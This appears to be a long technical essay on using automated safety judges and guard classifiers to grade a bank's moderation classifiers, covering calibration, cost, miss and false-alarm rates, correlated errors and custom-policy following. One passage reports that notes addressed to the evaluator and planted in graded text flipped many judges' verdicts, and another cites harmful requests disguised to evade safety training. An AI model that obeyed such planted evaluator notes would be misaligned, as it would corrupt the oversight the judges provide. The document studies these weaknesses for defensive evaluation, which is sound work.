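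Some guard classifiers, such as Llama Guard, have a list of categories in their prompt that developers can edit. But training can weaken a model's response to such edits. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four judges that other groups had fine-tuned from open models. On two of them, they tried rewriting the prompt to ask about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and the scores barely changed. They concluded that fine-tuning had turned general models into classifiers for one task. The models were from 2023, so the study doesn't show how well current ones follow a new policy.

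Cappy, the 2023 scoring model that Ghosh and colleagues name as a possible feedback source, is much smaller, with about 360 million parameters. It takes an instruction and a candidate answer and scores how well the answer fits, from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on tasks with known answers, with correct answers scored 1, wrong ones 0, and machine-written ones in between according to their overlap with the correct answer. To label the transfer question, the bank could put its policy and the message in the instruction, then have Cappy score "violation" and "no violation" as candidate answers. If they scored 0.55 and 0.41, the label would be "violation".

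Cappy would be a weak safety judge, though. Its training rewarded correct answers to ordinary language tasks, not compliance with a policy, and its underlying model accepts only about 512 tokens. A policy of the length OpenAI recommends would leave little or no room for the customer's message.

### Decision-only judges

A newer kind of judge takes a written policy, like an LLM judge, but returns only probabilities, like a scoring model. The best known is TypeSafe's Jev, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* dates to September 15, 2026. Jev takes a text and one or more questions of a fixed type. "Noul" questions ask whether a statement is true, "Choice" questions ask for one of several options, and "Score" questions ask for a level on a scale. Jev answers all the questions in a single pass through the network. An ordinary LLM judge needs another pass for each token it writes, so long explanations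 are slow.

The bank could ask a Noul question: "Does the customer want to exceed the limit without the bank's approval?" The answer might be 0.58. With few extra resources, it could add a Choice question about what the customer wants, with the options "evade the limit", "raise it" and "neither". Wang and Gao similarly used four questions per log, which covered the overall risk score, whether the agent had stayed within what the user authorised, whether its behaviour was safe in itself, and how severe the consequences were. Their ordinary LLM judges had to fill in the same fields and add a rationale that quoted the log.

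The wording and type of the question still matter. Li and colleagues warn that Jev can give conflicting answers when the same binary question is put as a Choice, a Noul or a Score. When they paraphrased the instructions, its decision changed on 4 of 48 test cases. A bank that uses such a judge should settle on one wording, test it, and test again after any change.

Because these judges write no reasoning, they do best when the answer is visible in the text. Li and colleagues found Jev within three points of GPT-6 Astra on such tasks but much further behind on mathematics, code and logic. Most moderation is closer to the first kind of task, but some cases require calculation. For example, if a customer proposes four payments of £3,000 under a £10,000 limit, the judge has to add them up to see that they break the bank's rule.

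### Calibration

A probability is only useful as feedback if it means what it appears to mean. A judge is *calibrated* if its verdicts are right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To check this, the bank could compare a judge's verdicts on 1,000 messages with its reviewers' labels:

| Judge's confidence | Messages | Verdicts that were right | Share right | Gap |
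|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each row, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 points. This is the *expected calibration error*, usually written as 0.045. Here the judge is somewhat overconfident, which affects the expert weights. When it states 95% confidence, the relative weight change is about 0.9 times that of a firm label. The true figure of 90% would justify only 0.8 times, so each of these updates is about an eighth too large.

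Subramanian measured calibration errors of 0.038 to 0.087 for four ordinary LLM judges and 0.019 for Jev, a decision-only judge. Other decision-only judges ranged from 0.024 to 0.132, so a decision-only judge isn't necessarily well calibrated.

Calibration is different from accuracy. If 5% of the bank's messages are violations, a scorer that returns 0.05 for every message is perfectly calibrated but useless. The bank also needs the judge to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Jev did fairly well at this in Li and colleagues' test on 4,850 benchmark items. It was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 60%, and 98% of the time when its confidence was 100%. About 50 of the 2,332 verdicts it gave with 100% confidence were still counted as errors, although some of the benchmark's own labels were wrong.

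Developers usually correct poor calibration with *temperature scaling*. This converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts back. A temperature above 1 makes the judge less confident. Developers choose the value that best fits a set of labelled cases. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for Jev on each of three datasets and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. These would change a stated confidence of 95% to 99%, 80% and 66% respectively. On new cases from the same datasets, the adjustment improved Jev's probabilities for one dataset and worsened them for the other two. A correction fitted to public data is therefore unlikely to suit the bank's messages, and even one fitted to the bank's messages should be checked on newly labelled cases.

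### Price, speed and control

Li and colleagues measured how long the hosted judges took and how much they cost on the same 120 items. The table shows these figures alongside the practical differences between the kinds of judge.

| Judge | Price per 1,000 labels | Median time per label | New policy without retraining | Gives reasons | Can run on the bank's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
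| GPT-6 Astra, a large LLM | $12.18 | 1.89 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper LLM | $0.51 | 0.87 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight LLM | $0.23–0.43 when hosted | 0.55 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jev, a decision-only judge | $0.04 | 0.15 s | Yes | No | No, but some similar models can |
| Guard classifier | Cost of hardware | Depends on hardware | Usually not | Usually only a category | Yes |
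| Reward model | Cost of hardware | Depends on hardware | No | No | Yes |
| Cappy | Cost of hardware | Depends on hardware | Only a very short one | No | Yes |

All of these are far cheaper than human reviewers. Even GPT-6 Astra's labels cost only about a fiftieth as much as those of Zefr's reviewers, though the reviewers labeled videos, which take longer to review than chat messages.

The hosted prices are for short inputs and verdicts without explanations. Jev's fee corresponds to about 1,000 tokens per item. Wang and Gao's agent logs were several times longer, and their LLM judges also had to write reasons and evidence. Those judges cost $1.32 to $14.89 per 1,000 logs, compared with $0.20 for Jev. The slowest judges had median times above 30 seconds, while Jev took about one second.

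Running a judge in-house no longer requires a data centre. The larger of OpenAI's two safety judges is a version of GPT-OSS 120B and fits on a single data-centre processor, the H100, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and produces five labels a second, 1,000 labels cost about $0.17. The price per label rises steeply if the processor is idle most of the day, as it would be with only the bank's 10,000 messages to label. Subramanian ran a decision-only judge with four billion parameters on a laptop, and Perplexity has published the parameters of its larger Decider, which is also decision-only.

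A compliance reviewer who disagrees with a label can use the judge's rationale to check whether it misread the message or the policy, and can then rewrite the rule. A probability of 0.58 doesn't give the reviewer that information. To limit the expense of generating reasons, the bank could use a decision-only judge for routine labels and ask an LLM judge for reasons only on the cases it plans to audit.

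### Why not let the judge moderate directly?

A judge good enough to grade the experts could presumably replace them. Ghosh and colleagues' reason for keeping the experts is that people can't label everything, but that doesn't apply to an automated judge. Whether an automated judge should replace the experts depends on price and speed.

A company with a million messages a day might run three classifiers that each cost $0.05 per 1,000 messages, and use GPT-6 Astra as its judge to label a random 2% of the traffic.

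| Arrangement | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra labels every message | $12,182 |
| Three classifiers handle every message, GPT-6 Astra labels 2% | $150 + $244 = $394 |
| Jev labels every message | $44 |

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the ensemble cuts the bill by 97%. It also provides a larger sample. With 500 correct labels, a classifier that errs on 12% of cases would appear more accurate than one that errs on 10% about one time in six, if their errors are independent. With 20,000 labels a day, that would almost never happen. The larger sample is an advantage over a small compliance team, but it removes only the errors due to chance. If the judge systematically favours the worse classifier, adding labels makes that classifier more likely to be chosen.

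The table also shows when the saving disappears. Let J be the judge's price per message, E the cost of running the experts on one message, and s the share of messages that the judge samples. The ensemble is cheaper only if

E + sJ < J, or equivalently J > E / (1 − s)

With the figures above, the break-even price is about $0.15 per 1,000 labels. If only the leading expert runs on most messages, as in the AEGIS compliance phase, the break-even price falls to about $0.05. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Flash cost well above both figures, and Jev costs slightly less than the lower one. The cost of the experts is an assumption, so either Jev or the ensemble could be cheaper at a particular company. But the price argument for an ensemble, strong when GPT-4 was the obvious judge, no longer holds against every capable judge.

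Price may not be an obstacle for a small company. At 10,000 messages a day, GPT-6 Astra would cost the bank about $122 a day, or $44,000 a year. Delay is a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra's median time per judgment was 1.9 seconds, and one judgment in twenty took 3.9 seconds or more. Waiting for it to check both the customer's message and the chatbot's reply would double the delay. The guard model in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* adds only 2% to 10% to the total response time at realistic rates of harmful messages. When the judge only supplies feedback, the customer doesn't have to wait for it.

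Some companies use the judge on only part of their live traffic. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends what they flag to a larger reasoning judge. OpenAI said in 2025 that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing in some launches. Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which Jev decided the cases it was confident about and passed the other 31% to GPT-6 Astra. This cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra for everything and was 0.9 points more accurate. In OpenAI's design, harmful messages that the first classifiers miss never reach the judge. A company that uses such a filter still needs to check a random sample of the messages the filter lets through, which would catch a few of the harmful ones.

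A cheap, fast judge isn't necessarily the best moderator. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Users can also manipulate judges, whether those judges handle live traffic or only provide feedback, because users write the text being assessed. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers, the note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts. For other decision-only judges, the figure ranged from zero to 49%.

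The bank can add Jev to the ensemble as a fourth expert without first deciding whether it is better than the bank's classifiers. This raises the regret bound for 10,000 messages only from 148 to 167, and the ensemble then adjusts Jev's weight based on the feedback. That feedback has to come from another source, such as the compliance team or a stronger judge. If Jev graded itself, its labels would always match the feedback, so its loss would always be zero and it would end up with nearly all the weight however often it was wrong.

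## How often automated judges are wrong, and in which direction

Wang and Gao found that two judges had almost the same accuracy on a set of 3,615 logs of AI agents' actions. Jev was right about 80.2% of the logs for which it gave a valid verdict, and Qwen3-Next, a general language model, was right about 80.7%. But Jev caught 69% of the harmful logs, while Qwen3-Next caught only 14%. Jev also raised more false alarms, flagging about 17% of the safe logs compared with 1% for Qwen3-Next. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would favor Qwen3-Next by half a point, even though it missed most of the harmful logs.

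### Measuring the errors

A judge's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it labels safe, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases it labels unsafe. When the judge supplies feedback, a miss penalises the classifiers that caught the harm, and a false alarm penalises those that correctly let the message through.

Accuracy mixes the two rates, and when harm is rare it depends almost entirely on the safe cases. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages to the bank break its policy. These three judges are all 95% accurate:

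| Judge | Violations missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Moderate | 25 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Strict | 5 | 45 | 95% | 0.62 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between the judge and the reviewers, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of each label at random. The moderate judge and the reviewers both label 5% of messages unsafe, so p_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.045 / 0.095 = 0.47. For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.95, so kappa is 0, which shows that this judge is useless. But kappa is a single number, and the bank also needs to see both error rates.

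On one set of logs in Wang and Gao's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's valid verdicts were 92.9% accurate, but it caught only 10.6% of the harmful logs. Their figures imply that a judge that passed every log in that set would have been 92.4% accurate.

### Results for safety judges

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 chatbot replies, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, such as stories, and had people label the rewritten versions. The new labels for the stories all matched the original ones.

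| Judge | Accuracy | Missed | False alarms | Missed, as stories | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |

With 50 harmful and 50 safe replies, a single reply changes a figure in the error columns by two points, so small differences mean little, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful replies when they read like stories. WildGuard's accuracy fell by only two points, to 91%, but its misses rose from one to six. Llama Guard 3 instead became slightly stricter. Bullet points, by contrast, made all four judges a little more accurate.

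The even split between harmful and safe replies also makes the judges' alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. At the bank, with 50 violations per 1,000 messages, Llama Guard 3's original error rates would produce 48 correct alarms and 114 false ones, so 70% of its "unsafe" labels would be wrong. Ordinary banking questions are probably easier to recognise as safe than the replies in this test, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 5% for half the alarms to be correct.

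Studies differ on whether automated judges more often miss harmful content or flag safe content. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on equal amounts of safe and unsafe content and found that they tend to avoid false alarms by letting more harmful content through, though this varies widely by kind of harm. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some block a great deal of safe content. One of the better-balanced models missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

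General-purpose language models raised many false alarms on real conversations. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected screenshots that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted on Reddit. Twenty models sorted 2,123 of these conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm", with accuracies from 26% to 86%. The Claude and Mistral models had similar accuracies (78% to 83% and 78% to 79%), but the Claude models raised false alarms on 9% to 26% of the harmless conversations and the Mistral models on 53% to 90%. In one harmless role-play, a character screams as a man drags them away, and some models labelled it physical aggression. Manipulation was the hardest category, and for all 20 models, more than a fifth of the conversations they labelled manipulative were something else.

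These false-alarm rates are probably higher than a company would see in ordinary use. A conversation entered the dataset only if at least four of six screening models flagged it as unsafe, so the harmless conversations in it are ones that tend to fool language models. But the accuracy figures may be too high. One person labelled the conversations, and the first labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the models' most common answer. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the models' predictions.

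The worst results come from Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They gathered 6,642 human labels for four open models' replies to harmful requests, most of which were disguised to get past the models' safety training. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges tested, including a classifier from the AEGIS project, did little better than chance.

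This study has a similar selection problem. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People found just 22% of those harmful, so more than three in four of StrongREJECT's flags were false. Every harmless reply in the set was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and any harmful reply it missed was left out. The near-chance accuracy applies to these difficult cases, not to a bank's normal traffic, although users who attack a chatbot produce difficult cases on purpose.

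### Where the errors come from

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safe replies go together in the data that judges learn from. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 language models pairs of replies that were identical except for an apology at the start of one, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but nine of the models clearly favoured the reply with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The effect was smaller when the two replies came from different chatbots, as in normal use. An apology then shifted the share of comparisons a chatbot won by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the replies shifted it by up to 29.

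A high rate of agreement with people didn't make a judge robust. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human annotators most often of the 11 judges, at 71%, but was easily swayed by apologies. Command R Plus, the most robust, agreed 62% of the time, the joint lowest rate. If most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by treating apologies as a sign of safety. Such a judge could pass a reply in which the bank's chatbot says it is sorry, it can't help anyone avoid the limit, and then explains how to split a payment.

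A judge can even ignore the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a guard classifier to detect harm in a chatbot's reply while the chatbot is still writing it. In their first training set, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the question alone. They tested for this by pairing a safe and a harmful reply to the same question, and the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. At the bank, such a guard would often give the same label to a reply about requesting a higher limit and one about evading the limit. They then trained the guard further on 106,043 replies designed around its failures. The final version's average F1 on six English test sets was 83.6, up from 72.8, with 38% fewer false alarms.

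Single words can also trigger false alarms from a guard. Lenin and colleagues list "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" meaning photography, and "kill the lights" as examples. Slang probably causes the opposite error. If users adopt an innocent word for a drug, a judge trained before that usage spread is unlikely to flag it.

Judges also seem to do worse on long conversations. In Wang and Gao's tests, Jev's F1 fell from 85 on logs of five to eight steps to 58 on logs of more than 16. The F1 of GLM-5.2, the best of the ordinary LLM judges, fell from 79 to 51. Length may not be the only cause, because most of the long logs came from one collection, on which every judge had its lowest score.

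A second version of the HaloGuard classifier, trained on 17 languages, reached an average F1 of 83.1 across them, compared with 78.1 for the best competing guard. That average can hide a language in which HaloGuard does badly, so a bank with many Polish-speaking customers should test it on Polish.

Judges also favour text like their own, perhaps partly because they make the same mistakes as the models they grade. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions, using the answers of strong models as the key. Whenever the judge and the graded model made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as right. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated stronger models. A bank whose chatbot and judge come from the same developer should expect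 some of this leniency.

### Errors that judges share

The more a judge's errors are correlated with a classifier's, the fewer of the classifier's mistakes it catches. With error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation of φ (phi) between the errors,

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of LLM judges. If a classifier and a judge each mislabeled 10% of the bank's messages and their errors were correlated at that level, both would be wrong on 4.5% of the messages. The judge would catch only 55 of every 100 mistakes the classifier made, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

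Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers. They answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had answered each question too. To express how much information a panel of k judges provides, Kohli converted the correlation into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason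 first made things slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46.

Those questions were not about safety, but Schwinn and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety judges. On the replies that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% and another's from 59% to 30%. If the errors had been independent, neither judge's accuracy would have changed. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

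Better models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

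A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every one of its members, even though it amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap, 0.44 against 0.39, and in each of that study's three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Buying a judge from another company is therefore sensible, but the bank should measure how much that judge's errors overlap with the classifiers'. With a panel, a company also doesn't need to know which judge is best, which it can't find out without human labels.

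Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposing biases. For example, one preferred whichever reply came first, and another preferred the second. Apologies in the replies and the order of the replies affected the panel much less than they affected most single judges, but they still had some effect. The panel's agreement with people was 70%, no better than that of the best single judge.

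Shared errors are less of a problem in some tasks. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched security logs for suspicious activity, and most false alarms were raised by only one or two models each, so a vote could remove many of them. A log contains many things a model could flag by mistake, whereas a safety label has only two values, so two judges that are wrong about the same message always give it the same label.

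### Mistakes and disagreements

People also disagree about safety labels. The AEGIS annotators disagreed on about a quarter of cases, so some of a judge's apparent errors must be reasonable answers to unclear questions. Others come from study design. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told the judges to declare a tie when two replies were equally safe, but encouraged the human annotators to pick the better-written one. This would lower agreement between the judges and the annotators even if the judges made no mistakes about safety. Vague standards can also make a judge look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that when people are very unsure how to label something, the correlation between their scores and a judge's can be artificially high.

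To separate mistakes from disagreements, Kohli looked only at 179 questions to which at least 80% of people had given the same answer. The nine judges still provided only about 2.7 independent votes, so unclear questions can't be the main reason the judges make mistakes on the same questions.

Researchers can also construct cases where the right answer is clear. Adding an apology to the start of a reply doesn't change how safe it is. Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs are identical except that one reply is safe and the other unsafe, so a guard that gives both the same label must be wrong about one of them. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote replies as stories, people's labels stayed the same, so the HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses were mistakes.

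People's errors are less closely linked than those of language models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine judges. But those annotators came from a large crowd, and members of a compliance team who train together and discuss difficult cases would probably share more of their mistakes.

The bank could apply the same distinction to its own judge by having two or three reviewers label a sample of messages independently, without seeing the judge's labels. It would then calculate the judge's miss and false-alarm rates on the messages where all the reviewers agreed. Messages on which they disagreed would show where the policy needs a clearer rule, but writing that rule may not be enough to change the judge's labels. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13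 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they had already learned.

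## Whether automated judges follow a custom safety policy

Suppose the bank's policy forbids its chatbot to recommend particular investments. A customer asks whether to move £5,000 of savings into an index fund, and the chatbot says yes and gives sensible reasons. Most general language models would label that reply harmless, but it violates the bank's policy. Conversely, a general model may flag a harm-reduction charity's chatbot for telling people who use drugs which combinations are most dangerous, even though the charity's policy allows it.

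Such replies may be too rare to affect a judge's overall accuracy much, but a judge that mislabels them will penalise the classifiers that follow the policy.

### Redefining what counts as harm

Alloula and colleagues, at Oxford University and the AI company Cohere, split a judge's work into two steps. The judge must first understand the item by identifying which kind of harm it mentions, if any, and how severe the mention is. It must then apply the policy, which defines which combinations of kind and severity are unsafe. Human annotators recorded the kind and severity for every item, so the researchers could work out the correct label under a changed policy without anyone relabeling the items.

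The 13 judges were ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three trained for safety work (Llama Guard 4, a guard model from NVIDIA, and gpt-oss-safeguard). Each judge labelled the main test set, 779 user prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, under different policies. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of safe prompts labelled correctly and the share of unsafe prompts labelled correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

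| Policy in the judge's prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Within about 2 points of the standard policy |
| Standard: harmful content in five categories is unsafe, neutral information about them is safe | 67.2% |
| Variant A: any mention of self-harm is safe, any sexual content is unsafe | 57.5% |
| Variant B: any mention of the five categories is unsafe, even neutral information | 54.1% |
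| Sports: only mentions of ball sports are unsafe | Above 95% for most judges, on a separate and much easier set of texts |

Removing the standard policy made almost no difference, probably because it resembles the policies that developers train their models on. When the judges were given variants that differ from those policies, they changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when more than 15% should have changed.

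The sports result suggests that the judges can follow instructions. They could also use new facts about an item. In a second set of 194 English prompts, which contained slang and events too recent for most of the models to know, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. So a note in the prompt can help with the first step, understanding, but the judges mostly failed at the second step.

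The judges failed to follow a custom policy mainly when it changed the limits of a familiar kind of harm. When Alloula and colleagues applied the sports policy to the original prompts, every prompt counted as safe, even the truly harmful ones, and most judges labelled them safe. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, were among the exceptions and mislabelled 15% to 45% of the prompts.

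Alloula and colleagues then removed the idea of safety from the task by asking the judges to sort prompts into "1" and "2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe", using the same criteria. This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the two variants. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, with the largest gain, from 57.5% to 68.1%, for Variant A on the multilingual prompts. But when the judges also saw the chatbots' replies, accuracy under Variant B fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. Neutral labels are easy for the bank to try, but they may lead a judge to change verdicts that were correct.

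Some judges adapted to the custom policies more than others, and a judge that adapted to one variant tended to adapt to the other. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Adaptability was not reliably related to accuracy under the standard policy, so the bank can't rely on a leaderboard to find an adaptable judge.

These results may understate what current judges can do, because GPT-5.2 is a year old and the judges were prompted to answer without explaining. A judge that first writes out how the rule applies might follow it more often.

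### Moving the threshold and rewording the rule

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, made a milder change. Five judges assessed logs of AI agents' actions, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. The lenient version replaced "must not" with "should avoid", for example, and "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". The four inexpensive judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and the larger GPT-5.6-sol changed 59%. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

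The verdicts changed in the right direction, but the number of changes may have been wrong. The logs came from ASSEBench, a dataset in which people labelled each case under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that the two human labels differed on half the cases. If the 200 logs in this test had the same split, about half the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2, at 70.5%, would then have changed too many verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 32%, too few.

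They also tested whether verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes. A language model rewrote the policy in three ways: it restructured sentences, swapped words for equally strong ones, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning on six points, such as the scope of the rule and its exceptions. Language models sometimes give a different answer to an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted that chance variation:

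extra changes = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a plain rerun

| Judge | Changes from strict to lenient | Changes on a plain rerun | Extra changes, all rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Share of changes that were unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 31% |
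| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 31% |

Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest effect of a rewording, for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the exceptions were moved, but their detailed results show 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when sentences were restructured. A compliance officer might well make either edit just for readability. Even irrelevant additions such as version numbers and review notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe.

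The last column counts a change as unreasonable if the rewording kept the policy's meaning and the case was clear, meaning that people gave it the same label under both standards. For the four cheaper judges, the share of unreasonable changes was 18% to 43%. Weng and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because moving an exception to the front may change which obligation seems most important. Without that rewording, the range is 15% to 34%. But half of the sample is ambiguous, compared with only about 10% of ASSEBench. Clear cases are more common in ordinary use, so they would probably account for a larger share of the changes there.

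Rewording the policy changed no more of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts than running the same prompt again, so its 31% figure probably reflects chance variation that happened to fall on clear cases. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict should remove much of that variation. It wouldn't remove Gemini 3 Flash's sensitivity to wording, because that judge gave nearly the same answers each time it saw the same text.

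In Weng and colleagues' results, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed at least three times as many of each judge's verdicts as any rewording did. This suggests that wording matters less than they conclude, which is that judges react with comparable strength to real and cosmetic changes in a policy. Still, if a few per cent of labels depend on sentence order, that is a lot when the bank is trying to separate two classifiers whose error rates differ by two points.

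### Why one study found rigid judges and the other didn't

The two studies used different material. Developers train language models heavily on what users may ask about self-harm, sex or violence. They probably train them less on whether an agent should have deleted a file or sent an email, so this training is less likely to keep a judge of agent logs from following a custom policy.

The two studies also tested different kinds of policy change. Variant A reversed the treatment of whole categories, while Weng and colleagues only moved a threshold, and a sensible person could defend either the strict or the lenient position. Variant B also moved a threshold, but so far that asking where to find resources on self-harm counted as unsafe, and the judges didn't follow it. Judges may readily follow policies within the range of ordinary opinion but not policies outside it. That would explain both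 studies' results, but it is a guess, since neither study tried both kinds of change on the same items.

If it is right, the charity has the harder problem. Like Variant A, its policy requires the judge to pass content that safety training taught it to flag. The bank's ban on investment recommendations is closer to the sports rule, because it prohibits content that the model doesn't strongly associate with danger. But recommendations are harder to recognise than ball sports, and a judge may be less likely to mark a reply as a violation when it is useful and polite.

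### Judges trained to read a policy

Guards with a fixed list of harms do badly on unfamiliar rules. *Poly-Guard* bases its test cases on written policies from several fields and reports results for each rule. On one set of 14 rules, one guard averaged 0.03 and another 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. A guard that averaged 0.37 scored 0.83 on one rule and zero on another. The bank would therefore learn little from a guard's average score about how that guard handles the bank's own rule.

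One remedy is to train a guard on thousands of different policies so that it learns to apply whichever one it is given. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000 rules and then 40,000 policies. Other models wrote a conversation for each policy, and GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time. The researchers trained DynaGuard on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets, then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to the same input and reinforces those that score above the average for that input.

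DynaGuard's test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations governed by rules that don't appear in the training data. The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard reached an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, 20.9 for WildGuard and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. The improvement came from training on custom policies. In an experiment with a four-billion-parameter model, training on those policies alone raised F1 on DynaBench from 26.7 to 75.4, while training on ordinary safety data alone raised it only to 33.3. The custom policies contained no standard list of harms, but training on them also raised the model's F1 on WildGuard's safety test from 41.0 to 68.0. Learning to follow rules seems to carry over to spotting harm better than the reverse.

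DynaBench deliberately includes some policies that contradict ordinary safety norms. Some forbid language that standard guard models would allow, and others allow content that those models might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. The overall score combines results on these policies with results on policies about counting, long conversations and company procedures, so it doesn't show how well DynaGuard follows the contradictory ones.

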